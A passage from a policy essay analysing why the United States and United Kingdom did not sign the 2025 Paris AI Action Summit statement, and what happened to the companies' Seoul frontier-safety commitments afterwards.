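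### The case for a change of subject

In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the statement a "welcome shift" from a rhetoric of AI safety that focused on existential threats. They thought it reflected widely shared concerns about human rights, sustainability, inclusion and, above all, the future of work. In their view, an AI economy that serves workers needs measures such as antitrust enforcement and strong unions, and safety is the wrong general heading for such rules. They shared the French AI commission's suspicion that safety rules can protect large incumbents, and they saw the statement's priority of avoiding market concentration as relevant to that problem. A blunter commentary in Tech Policy Press dismissed the risks stressed at earlier summits as far-fetched and regretted that the US and the UK had not helped to take those risks off the agenda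 by signing.

The Oxford argument is a good defence of what the statement includes, but a weaker one of what it leaves out. Jobs and market power deserve a place in an international text on AI, and Bletchley's declaration had given them little or none. But help with biological weapons, one of the dangers named in Seoul, is serious even for someone who finds talk of human extinction absurd. The statement could have covered both subjects, since the leaders in Seoul had covered safety, innovation and inclusion in nine paragraphs.

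The statement also did little to address the concerns that the three academics welcomed. It offered observatories on jobs but no measures to protect workers, and it listed avoiding market concentration as a priority but set out no action to achieve it. Tasioulas and his co-authors put "missed opportunity" in the title of their article, mainly because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

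### How much the wording could matter

All the summit texts, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, are non-binding, and the EU approved the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument". According to heise online, France itself played down the value of the final declaration once the two refusals were known. On this view, critics and supporters were arguing over wording that would have had little effect.

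That view has some support, because even the more specific wording agreed in Seoul had not led to any public threshold proposals. Stronger verbs in Paris would not have guaranteed a better result.

Still, a non-binding text can give officials a task and a reason to ask for staff and money. The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit without a treaty. The Paris statement led to similar practical work on energy and jobs. An official who wanted to continue work on thresholds after February 2025 would have had to cite the Seoul text, whose deadline had already passed.

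## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The Paris statement was non-binding and set no rules, so signing it would have committed a government to very little. The United States and the United Kingdom still refused, apparently for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that governments worried too much about safety, while the British government complained that the statement did too little about security.

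### Vance's speech

Vance spoke at the Grand Palais on 11 February 2025 for about fifteen minutes. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said at the start that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he associated with an earlier summit. He thought that meetings on new technology were often too averse to risk, and that AI called for the opposite attitude. He then made four points:

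- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship.
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive, not replace them.

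Vance also argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". In his view, the people who demand regulation most aggressively are very often those who already lead the market, so a government should ask whom a proposed safety rule would serve. He cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which he said burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs and led some companies to block European users. France's AI commission had voiced a similar suspicion a year earlier.

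This is a fair worry about rules that apply to every company, since a large firm can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more customers. It applies less to the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models, because the start-ups and graduate students whom Vance promised to protect can rarely afford to train one. Not every incumbent in Paris was asking for more rules, either. When Sky News pressed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he said that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*.

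Vance was sharpest about foreign rules. He said the administration was troubled by reports that some governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept" this. He criticised both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He also warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, which Hallam took as a veiled reference to China.

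Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end of his speech, he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, who fought in the American Revolution, and said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but tools for liberty in the right ones. He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

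In the comparison to a sword, AI is dangerous only through the person who wields it. That covers one of the two dangers that ministers had named in Seoul, help with chemical or biological weapons. It does not cover the other, an AI system that evades human oversight, because a sword cannot act on its own.

### An explanation that never mentioned the text

In his speech, Vance did not mention the statement or object to any of its clauses. Washington gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign, Reuters reported, so commentators used the speech as the explanation. John Tasioulas did so in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, where he took Vance's main argument to be that the debate on AI should shift from safety to opportunity.

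The speech is only a partial guide, because much of it does not conflict with what the other governments signed.

| Vance's position | Nearest passage in the Paris statement | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive regulation could kill the industry | A priority to make innovation thrive; no new rules | Slight |
| Regulation can entrench incumbents | A priority to avoid market concentration | Slight |
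| AI should benefit workers | Observatories on jobs, and support for "social dialogue" | Slight |
| AI needs much more reliable power | Sustainable AI, and an observatory on its energy use | Possible |
| International rules should foster AI, not strangle it | A UN dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel | Possible |
| Governments should not police opinions they consider misinformation | A promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" | Direct |

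The conflict over misinformation is the most interesting because it concerns the statement's only "We will" sentence. Vance said it was one thing to protect a child from a predator online and another to stop an adult from reading an opinion that the government dislikes. An administration with that view had good reason to reject the sentence. But no American official has publicly given this reason, so it is an inference from Vance's remarks and the statement.

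Press reports pointed to other wording. *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025), a Press Association story published by LBC the day after the summit, mentioned reported American concerns about a text that called for "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable" AI. The official who told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off may have been referring to one of the six priorities, reinforcing international cooperation, which *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* quotes directly after that remark.

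The objection to "inclusive" fits Vance's speech fairly well. He complained that governments, businesses and nonprofits had used AI to promote unpopular social agendas, and cited image generators that showed George Washington as black. But Donald Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes, and the first of those principles is headed "Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being".

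The explanation based on the United Nations is harder to judge. Vance asked for international regimes that would encourage AI, so he was not rejecting such regimes altogether. CSIS notes that American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance of AI at the time of the Paris summit, though they did so that September. China's signature cannot have been a sufficient reason either, since the United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China in 2023.

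Worldcrunch argued that the problem was the worldview behind the statement, not its language. This is the most convincing explanation, because the reported objections cover so much of the text. Even if France had removed "inclusive" and "sustainable" from the title, the statement would still have been built around UN processes and development goals. A source close to the organisers told the business news site PYMNTS that they had expected the Americans to abstain, given US resistance to strict regulation. The US administration was also three weeks old and had inherited a text that its predecessor had contributed to, so it had little stake in the result.

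### Britain's two reasons

A British government spokesperson said the government "agreed with much" of the declaration but thought it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street also said the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", as the Press Association reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

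The text supports both complaints. The statement acknowledges nine sets of existing international initiatives, from UN resolutions to the work of the G20, without suggesting which of them should do what. It does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. Stuart Russell, who had already condemned the draft, criticised the final text on similar grounds in Paris. He told Carroll (2025), in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*, that the only method it offered for achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless".

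Yet a government that agrees with most of a non-binding text can usually sign it and say publicly what is missing. Britain had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, though neither settled who should govern AI. If it wanted the statement to cover military questions, that would have been a new demand, because the footnote limiting the text to civilian uses follows "the approach of previous Summits", including the one Britain hosted. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

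Ministers gave little further explanation. On the day of the summit the AI minister, Feryal Clark, referred only to "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with", MLex reported. On 26 February Lord Vallance, a science minister, repeated the two official reasons in a written answer, available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 7 March Clark added, in an answer available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: International Cooperation* (2025), that Britain had "worked hard" on the wording but that the negotiators could not agree on every part.

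On 29 April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked Vallance which words the government had wanted to remove. He offered to write to her with the precise details, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th April 2025* (2025). In July, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote to a different peer, giving the same two reasons in almost the same words without naming a clause.

The official complaint was about what the text lacked, but anonymous sources gave a rather different impression. A British government source cited by PYMNTS spoke of specific language that Britain had been unable to amend, and someone close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". The two accounts could both be true if Britain found some passages too restrictive for its plans to expand the AI industry and others too weak on security. The phrase "opportunity and security"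 would cover both complaints, but nobody outside the talks can tell which mattered more without seeing the proposed amendments.

Britain declined to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but it signed other agreements in Paris on sustainable AI, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. Its objection to the statement, whatever it was, therefore did not extend to the whole French agenda.

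### Did Britain follow Washington?

Downing Street denied on the day that Britain was following the United States, saying "This isn't about the US". Alex Norris, a communities minister, repeated the denial on Sky News the next morning and said the government made decisions based on what was best for the British people. Many people doubted these denials. MLex mentioned speculation that Britain had mainly wanted to side with the United States to encourage further cooperation. Tasioulas thought the refusal reflected both strategic alignment with Washington and an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

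The British government had a motive to side with the United States. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, including from Britain, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately because it wanted good relations with both Washington and the EU. UKAI, a British trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners. It also questioned how to reconcile environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy. This concern was closer to Vance's argument than to anything in the official British explanation.

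Britain had a motive to please the Trump administration, but this does not prove that it declined to sign for that reason. Its conduct in Paris and afterwards differed from Washington's in some ways. It signed a separate agreement on sustainability, an odd choice if pleasing the administration was its only aim. Its ministers also kept warning about severe risks in terms that Vance avoided.

Britain's objections may well have been sincere, but they were probably not strong enough for it to refuse alone. If the United States had signed, Britain would have been the only G7 government to refuse, since Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan all signed. It would have had to explain why the country that started the summits had rejected the latest text. The American refusal removed most of that embarrassment. It also made signing more awkward, because Britain would have had to side publicly with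 France and China against its closest ally.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised the UK's decision in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said that the country risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. The charity was mainly concerned about AI-generated misinformation, the one risk that the statement addressed.

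### From safety to security

On 14 February, three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, who had represented Britain in Paris in place of the prime minister, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI.

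The timing of the new name suggests that it may have been a second concession to Washington, and part of the announcement supports this reading. Both the press release and the speech stressed that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, two subjects on which Vance had just criticised other governments.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic". He said the institute's scientists were studying how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, help them commit cyberattacks, and undermine human control. These include both of the dangers that ministers had named in Seoul. He also reported that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get around its safeguards.

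The press release is less clear on this point, because its examples of serious risks include weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, but not loss of control. A written statement to Parliament ten days later, in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), returned to the subject, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

According to the press release, the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. His claim is plausible, since the institute had tested models for dangerous capabilities since its foundation. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute argued that the change was more serious because the partnership with the defence laboratory turned the government's attention towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It warned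 that such systems could threaten national security because they were vulnerable to cyberattack.

The new name helps explain the refusal in Paris. Ministers had presumably prepared the change before the summit, so they were already presenting AI risk as a matter of national security when they read a statement that did not mention national security. This supports the official reason better than anything ministers said in Parliament, but it does not show that the omission was decisive. A government with these priorities could still have signed the statement and announced the change three days later.

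The shift also affected how much the public could learn. Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their weights were public, but said that Britain could not discuss the results publicly and would share them with allies. A security agency has good reasons for this secrecy, since publishing ways to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, but an official stocktake of the company frameworks would have needed a public result.

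### Fifty-eight states

Accounts of the summit differ on how many governments signed. The clearest count comes from the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, which includes 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's release of 11 February also numbers its states from 1 to 58, but it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it includes only 57 states. It also lists 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face.

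| Source | Total | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | No duplicates |
| MLex | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Agrees with Canada's list |
| LBC | 57 countries, the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission | The same total, with the Vatican counted separately |
| BBC | 60 countries | Probably counts the EU and the African Union as countries |
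| Computer Weekly | 61 countries | Unclear |
| Los Angeles Times | More than 60 nations | Unclear, but may include organisations |

Of the 27 states that the UK Government lists as signatories of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 appear on Canada's list of Paris signatories. The six missing states are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. A state's absence from the list does not prove that it refused to sign, and reports of the summit discuss only the British and American decisions. China signed in Paris but had not signed the Seoul statement.

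The Paris statement had many signatories, but the two governments that mattered most to the earlier agreements did not sign it. Britain had started the series of summits and helped secure the company commitments. The United States was home to nine of the sixteen original companies.

### What the refusals meant for the Seoul commitments

Neither government renounced the Seoul commitments when explaining its refusal to sign. Vance did not mention them, and Clark said in a July 2025 answer that the British government expected all signatories to stand by them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, 2025). The refusals could not have cancelled the commitments, because companies had made them.

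Signing the Paris statement would not have done much for the Seoul commitments either. Comparing METR's lists of published frameworks with Canada's list of signatories shows only a weak connection between a country signing the statement and its companies publishing frameworks.

| Home government | Signed in Paris | Original Seoul companies | Companies with a framework by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
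| United States | No | 9 | 7, including xAI's draft |
| South Korea | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| France | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| China | Yes | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the nine American companies had published a framework, compared with three of the seven companies whose home governments signed the Paris statement. A government's signature in Paris is therefore a poor measure of whether companies in its country were keeping their promises, although the sample is small and the American companies included the largest developers, which had the most staff and the most critics.

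Vance's speech probably mattered more to the commitments than the missing American signature. Under the Seoul text, companies were to consult their home governments about thresholds where appropriate. If an American company found that a new model was close to its threshold for biological weapons, it might have to decide whether to delay the release for two months of further tests. Government scientists might still give it excellent technical advice, but it would have less reason to expect political credit for waiting after the vice president had said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

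Britain was better placed than the United States to defend the Seoul commitments, because it had helped to create them and still had an institute that worked with the leading developers. It also helped negotiate the Paris statement. If it was concerned that the statement neglected security, an obvious amendment would have been to call on the companies that had not yet published their frameworks to do so. The government has never said publicly whether it proposed such an amendment.

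## Early verdicts on whether voluntary commitments had lost political support

In the weeks after the Paris summit, researchers, lobbyists and campaigners argued over whether governments still supported the companies' voluntary safety promises. Most had a stake in the answer. They also meant different things by "support", so they could disagree about the summit even when they agreed on nearly all the facts.

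### The case that support had collapsed

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave one of the bleakest verdicts in a commentary for RUSI, writing that discussion of risk had been "excised" in Paris, which he thought went well beyond giving it a lower priority. He found discussion of present-day harms muted too, which counts against the idea that the summit had simply shifted its attention from distant dangers to current ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh had supported the Bletchley agenda from the start, and he admitted that he and many others in AI safety had underestimated how fast politics was changing. They had expected France to respect the Bletchley process even if its priorities differed.

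"Excised" is a little strong, since the summit had a trust track and the leaders promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. But it is close to right for severe risks and for what leaders discussed in public.

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, who also wanted the Bletchley work to continue, warned of an "AI safety winter". The phrase echoes the "AI winters" of earlier decades, when funding for AI research dried up. They thought governments could still avoid it, and they saw hopeful signs. Early drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, contained rules on managing frontier risks that they considered promising. They also read Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement as a possible sign that it would defend the Bletchley legacy, and imagined Britain and the EU forming a bloc for AI risk management.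 That reading was generous, given the reports that Britain had found some of the wording too restrictive.

The newsletter Transformer, which had leaked the draft statement, wrote that Paris was supposed to build on the promises made in Seoul but "ignored them entirely". The signatories did note the earlier commitments in the final text, but the criticism is fair about what leaders did to follow them up. Transformer concluded that the age of non-binding commitments had to end, although the Seoul promises whose neglect it regretted were themselves non-binding.

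Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, declared "It's over" in his essay on the summit, referring to the hope that the summits would lead governments to coordinate on safety. But even he did not claim that the companies' promises had collapsed along with the governments' interest. He called the company safety frameworks the likely concrete legacy of the series, and said he did not think all future international cooperation was dead.

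DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, was less invested in the Bletchley agenda but saw the same change of direction. Its *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described the emphasis on competition and growth as a significant change in AI policymaking.

### Promises that outlasted the politics

Peter Wildeford thought the companies' new frameworks showed voluntary commitments "continuing to work as designed", and he gave the summits much of the credit for the frameworks. But he thought pressure from governments had failed, and his main example was Mistral's missing framework.

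As a forecaster, Wildeford also warned against treating the mood in Paris as permanent. The consensus on AI had changed every year from 2022 to 2025, and he expected it to change again in 2026. The warning was sensible, but the prediction was weak because he did not say how much opinion would change or why.

His claim about the frameworks is easier to test. In March 2025 METR checked which elements appeared in each of the twelve published documents.

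| Element | Frameworks that included it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |

The only element all the frameworks shared was a provision for changing the document. Those from Cohere, xAI and Nvidia had no conditions for halting deployment or development, although paragraph IV of the Seoul text called for both. METR was not grading compliance, so a framework might contain something similar in another form. Still, "as designed" describes the publication of the frameworks better than their contents.

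Mowshowitz, starting from Wildeford's list of the advantages of voluntary commitments, set out four conditions under which he thought they made sense:

- There are few relevant companies, and others can hold them responsible.
- The companies are willing to cooperate.
- Outsiders can see what the companies are actually doing.
- Governments can and would step in if a company went dangerously back on its word.

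He thought only the first condition more or less held. He thought Meta's framework showed open disdain for the exercise, and he saw little prospect of transparency after Trump revoked Biden's executive order and California's governor vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. His reading of Meta is disputable, but the third and fourth conditions depend largely on governments, so if he was right about them, the companies' promises could not do well for long without political support.

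### Those who thought voluntary promises were never enough

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". His complaint covered more than safety, although news reports and other commentators often quoted the phrase as a verdict on safety. Anthropic argued in its statement that three subjects deserved more attention: keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI, AI's security risks, and the disruption AI might cause to work. The phrase alone doesn't show a concern about safety, since it could refer only to the first of these.

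Anthropic was pleased that companies had committed to safety frameworks, but wanted governments to "enforce the transparency of these plans" and make it easier to measure the most serious risks, including through outside evaluators. This was a limited request, since a law that enforced transparency would have made Mistral publish a framework but let it set its own thresholds.

Anthropic had a stake in the question. It had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and received The Midas Project's highest grade, so a duty to publish would have required little extra work from it and put more pressure on its competitors. Vance had warned about this situation, though his suspicion is less persuasive for a rule requiring publication than for one requiring expensive testing.

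Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the scientific report that the leaders had passed over, also said the summit had missed its opportunity. When the companies signed the commitments in Seoul, Tech Monitor had already reported his view that their promises needed to be accompanied by regulation. The columnist Parmy Olson, writing in the Deccan Herald (2025), wanted governments to regulate more boldly. She thought a call to put growth before safety would sound ludicrous in health care or aviation.

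For people who held this view, losing support for voluntary promises was a serious problem only if nothing binding took their place.

### Those who welcomed the change

On the day of Vance's speech, the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting European-style regulation. R Street is an American think tank that favours free markets and what it calls permissionless innovation, which means letting developers try new things without prior approval. The piece described the earlier summits as pessimistic events where "anti-innovation interest groups" had tried to slow or even pause AI development.

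That is a poor description of Seoul, where the host had made innovation one of its themes and the companies themselves promised to halt development in extreme cases. R Street had a better case on Europe. It argued that layers of restrictive rules had discouraged investment and left the continent without leading technology companies, and that democracies with weak AI industries would leave room for authoritarian states.

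Michael Richards, a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, called Vance's remarks "a much-needed paradigm shift". Richards (2025) wanted governments to rely mainly on existing laws and the United States to adopt a single national strategy. He cited the new name of Britain's AI Security Institute as a sign that other countries were also reconsidering safety. The name change is weak evidence of this, because the British government said the institute's work would not change.

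Neither R Street nor Richards mentioned the company frameworks. They objected to regulation, and a company that publishes its own limits is not being regulated. Someone who wants fewer laws might even prefer such frameworks, because they inform customers and investors without creating a regulator. A person could therefore welcome Vance's speech and still want the companies to keep their Seoul promises, although few people in Washington seem to have said so at the time.

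Müller and Spielkamp direct AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group that studies the social effects of automated systems. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they welcomed Current AI and the fact that AI's environmental impact had become a subject of international politics. But they thought France had largely copied the American approach of building ever larger models and data centres, which concentrates power in a few companies and uses huge amounts of energy. They did not discuss frontier safety.

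People worried about catastrophic risk were not the only ones who distrusted voluntary promises in February 2025. AlgorithmWatch dismissed the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France announced at the summit, because the coalition's founding document contained no enforceable obligations. It called such initiatives window-dressing unless proven otherwise.

### Four signs of political support

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "support". Four observable signs are more useful: whether the commitments were on official agendas, endorsed in official texts, officially reviewed, or made into law. Showing that support was lost also requires a comparison with when the companies signed.

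| Sign | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Score in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on official agendas | A headline announcement of the summit | Part of one track out of five; no presentations on the main stage | Weak |
| Endorsement in official texts | Leaders "note" the commitments by name | Leaders "note" earlier commitments without naming them | Weak |
| Official review | None arranged | None held, although France had promised one | Absent |
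| Conversion into law | A US executive order with reporting duties; a newly approved EU AI Act | US order revoked; EU code in draft; British promise to legislate | Mixed |

The voluntary commitments lost support most clearly on the summit agenda. The decline in the official texts was small, since the Seoul and Paris texts used the same verb for the commitments. The lack of a review in Paris did not show that governments had withdrawn support, because nobody had arranged one in Seoul either.

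Law is the hardest sign of political support to judge because the evidence is mixed. The US government had moved away from regulation, and the European Commission was withdrawing a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which the European Policy Centre called the wrong way forward. But the EU was also turning ideas from the voluntary commitments into a code connected to binding law, and Velasco and colleagues noted that the code's drafters could build on what companies promised at the summits. According to a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said that Britain would regulate AI and make companies give their models to its institute for testing, though a promise to legislate is much weaker evidence than a law.

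Richards complained that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering European-style rules. Their interest in such rules shows that not every American legislator shared the White House's position. By December 2025 Anthropic had a compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, alongside its voluntary policy.

Claire Dennis and her GovAI colleagues wrote in January, before the summit, that a successful meeting would secure the future of the series, bring in senior figures from the United States and China, and show progress on past commitments. India agreed to host the next meeting, but the series still lacked the clearer structure they wanted. China signed the statement, and the United States sent its vice president, who criticised safety policy there. The governments did not address companies' progress on their commitments at all. The result was more mixed than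 "collapse" suggests, and the summit fell furthest short on past commitments, the test that covered the Seoul promises.

### Did the Paris summit weaken the promises?

Behind many of the gloomier verdicts was a prediction about the companies. Wildeford came closest to spelling it out. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies keep voluntary safety promises only under public pressure.
2. The summits supplied much of that pressure.
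3. The Paris summit withdrew it.
4. The promises will therefore weaken.

The best evidence that companies need pressure to keep voluntary commitments comes from outside AI. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to study which American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to police their own conduct. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of compliance were less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace enforcement that deters.

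These findings suggest that the Seoul signatories' promises were more likely to reflect some real willingness because no government had explicitly threatened them with sanctions. But no regulator was checking whether they kept those promises, which was a serious weakness. The comparison may also be too favorable to the AI companies, because a plant that ignored its own promises still had to obey the Clean Air Act, while no comparable law backed most of the Seoul text in February 2025.

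The study supports a modified version of the first premise, that being watched has more effect than being threatened. Governments need not do all the watching. Short told Ruvinsky, who summarised the research for a general audience, that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". METR and The Midas Project were doing this for the Seoul commitments. Some companies also needed little pressure. Anthropic, for example, had published its policy before the first summit.

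Velasco and colleagues argued that regular summits kept companies accountable and gave their safety teams more influence. An employee who wants six more weeks for testing, for example, has a stronger case if the chief executive is about to meet ministers to discuss safety. The memo's contributors had some inside knowledge, since two of its thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind and people who had organised earlier summits joined its expert workshop. These ties also gave many of those involved an interest in the summits' success. Wang and colleagues likewise described the summits as an important process for generating voluntary commitments, but such a process does not necessarily make companies keep them.

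The rush of new frameworks just before the Paris summit is stronger evidence, since it suggests that the deadline led companies to publish them. The companies apparently prepared for scrutiny at the summit but did not receive it.

*The Paris summit withdrew it.* Here the argument needs to separate two changes, because the summit displayed one and helped to cause the other.

Governments had begun to turn away from safety before the Paris summit. In October 2024, before the American election, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) described France's emphasis on innovation as a possible "concerning detour" from the summits' original mission. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. R Street, which approved of the result, presented Vance's speech as the end of a one-month correction in American policy, while the European Policy Centre blamed the race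 between the United States and China. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote of a wider realignment. Vance would probably have given much the same speech if London had hosted the summit that week.

A British host would probably have asked the companies to present their frameworks, and might have set a date for the next versions. France did neither. The organisers chose the programme, and no change in Washington prevented them from reading out a list of the companies that had published. Partly because of their choices, companies left Paris without a new deadline or any reason to expect the next host to ask about the old one.

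By March 2025 there was little evidence on whether the promises would weaken. That month, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic had deleted from its website the promises it made to the Biden administration in 2023. Co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them. Those promises were separate from the Seoul commitments, and deleting them from the website did not in itself break them. The Midas Project had noticed the deletion, so the private scrutiny was working to some extent.

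Even if promises did weaken later, that would not show that the summit was responsible, because competition between companies could produce the same result. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from 2026, described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen them again. If a lack of summit pressure were the main cause, the frameworks that companies had hurried out for the deadline would be most at risk, whereas competition should lead the leading developers to retreat too, including those that had published early. In July 2026, Axios reported that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause. They included all three companies that had frameworks before Seoul. This fits competition somewhat better, though the list could not include companies that had never promised to pause.

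The argument is only partly convincing. Scrutiny does seem to help, the summit deadline provided some, and nobody in Paris set a new deadline. But this does not show that a better summit would have preserved the commitments.

### Proposals for splitting the summits

Before leaders arrived in Paris, Velasco and colleagues had already proposed the most detailed remedy, which was to divide each summit into two tracks. The first would deal with the governance of advanced AI and limit membership by criteria such as a country's AI capabilities. They provisionally listed fifteen countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, plus the EU. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. The second track would be open to many more countries and explore how AI could serve the public interest. Smaller meetings between the annual summits would check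 progress on earlier promises, and a small permanent team would carry the work from one host to the next.

Under this arrangement, Macron could have kept his investors, Current AI and the hundred delegations in the second track. In the first track, sixteen governments and institutions could have reviewed the company frameworks and asked Mistral for its own. The members of the first track would have set its agenda together, so the host could not have dropped the subject alone.

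However, the memo's design has a gap because it also leaves each host with final authority over what its summit delivers. Even if the members had insisted on discussing the frameworks, France could still have declined to publish a result. Thirteen of the fifteen countries on the list signed the Paris statement, and only the United States and Britain refused. A smaller group would have avoided much of the dispute about development goals, but it would not have changed the American vice president's opinion of safety rules.

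Campos and Touzet supported the two tracks as a first option. If that failed, they suggested a new forum, citing early nuclear diplomacy as a precedent. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, technical experts from rival governments met to share knowledge about civilian nuclear power. According to Campos and Touzet, such meetings drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create a lasting forum during the Cold War. Campos and Touzet criticized the Paris summit, but the Geneva conference was also largely about the benefits of a technology. On this account, an optimistic agenda can lead to work on safety if the right experts attend and have technical work to do.

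Ó hÉigeartaigh opposed bringing Bletchley's goals back into the summits. He expected that a meeting covering severe risk, economic growth and inclusion would confuse separate issues, set their supporters against one another and produce diluted agreements. He wanted a dedicated process for security risks, starting with cooperation between the British and American institutes and the leading companies, and later including allied countries. Singapore or another state on good terms with both sides might help to bring in China. The first shared projects could address criminal and terrorist attacks on infrastructure, which no major power wants.

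He also thought the Trump administration would be more likely to accept this narrower agenda, because it would apply only to the most advanced models and not require broad regulation. Before the summit, GovAI had similarly suggested that more emphasis on security would help keep the United States involved. Connor Axiotes, whom Mowshowitz quoted, made a simpler proposal that the safety institutes hold their own conferences, so that nobody would have to persuade each new host to care about the subject.

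Others differed on whether to continue the existing series. The European Policy Centre called engagement in the summits the best hope for international coordination and wanted Europe to enforce its own laws in the meantime. Some European officials told CSIS that Paris had produced so few tangible results that they were considering asking for the summits to end and concentrating on the UN and other existing bodies.

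A narrow security forum would probably get more technical work done than another summit of a hundred countries, but it would be less suited to checking the Seoul promises in public. Governments tend to keep security tests confidential, as Kyle had just said Britain would, and they could question a company that had published nothing thoroughly without its customers finding out.

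## What became of the Seoul follow-up from March 2025 to December 2026

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and did not adopt several researchers' proposal to divide it into two tracks. It widened the agenda again, from France's five themes to seven. Neither the summit's declaration nor its new company pledges mentioned the companies' Seoul commitments. By then, however, California had made one of those commitments, publishing a safety framework, a legal duty for the largest developers, and the European Union had put a similar provision in the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act.

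### New Delhi, February 2026

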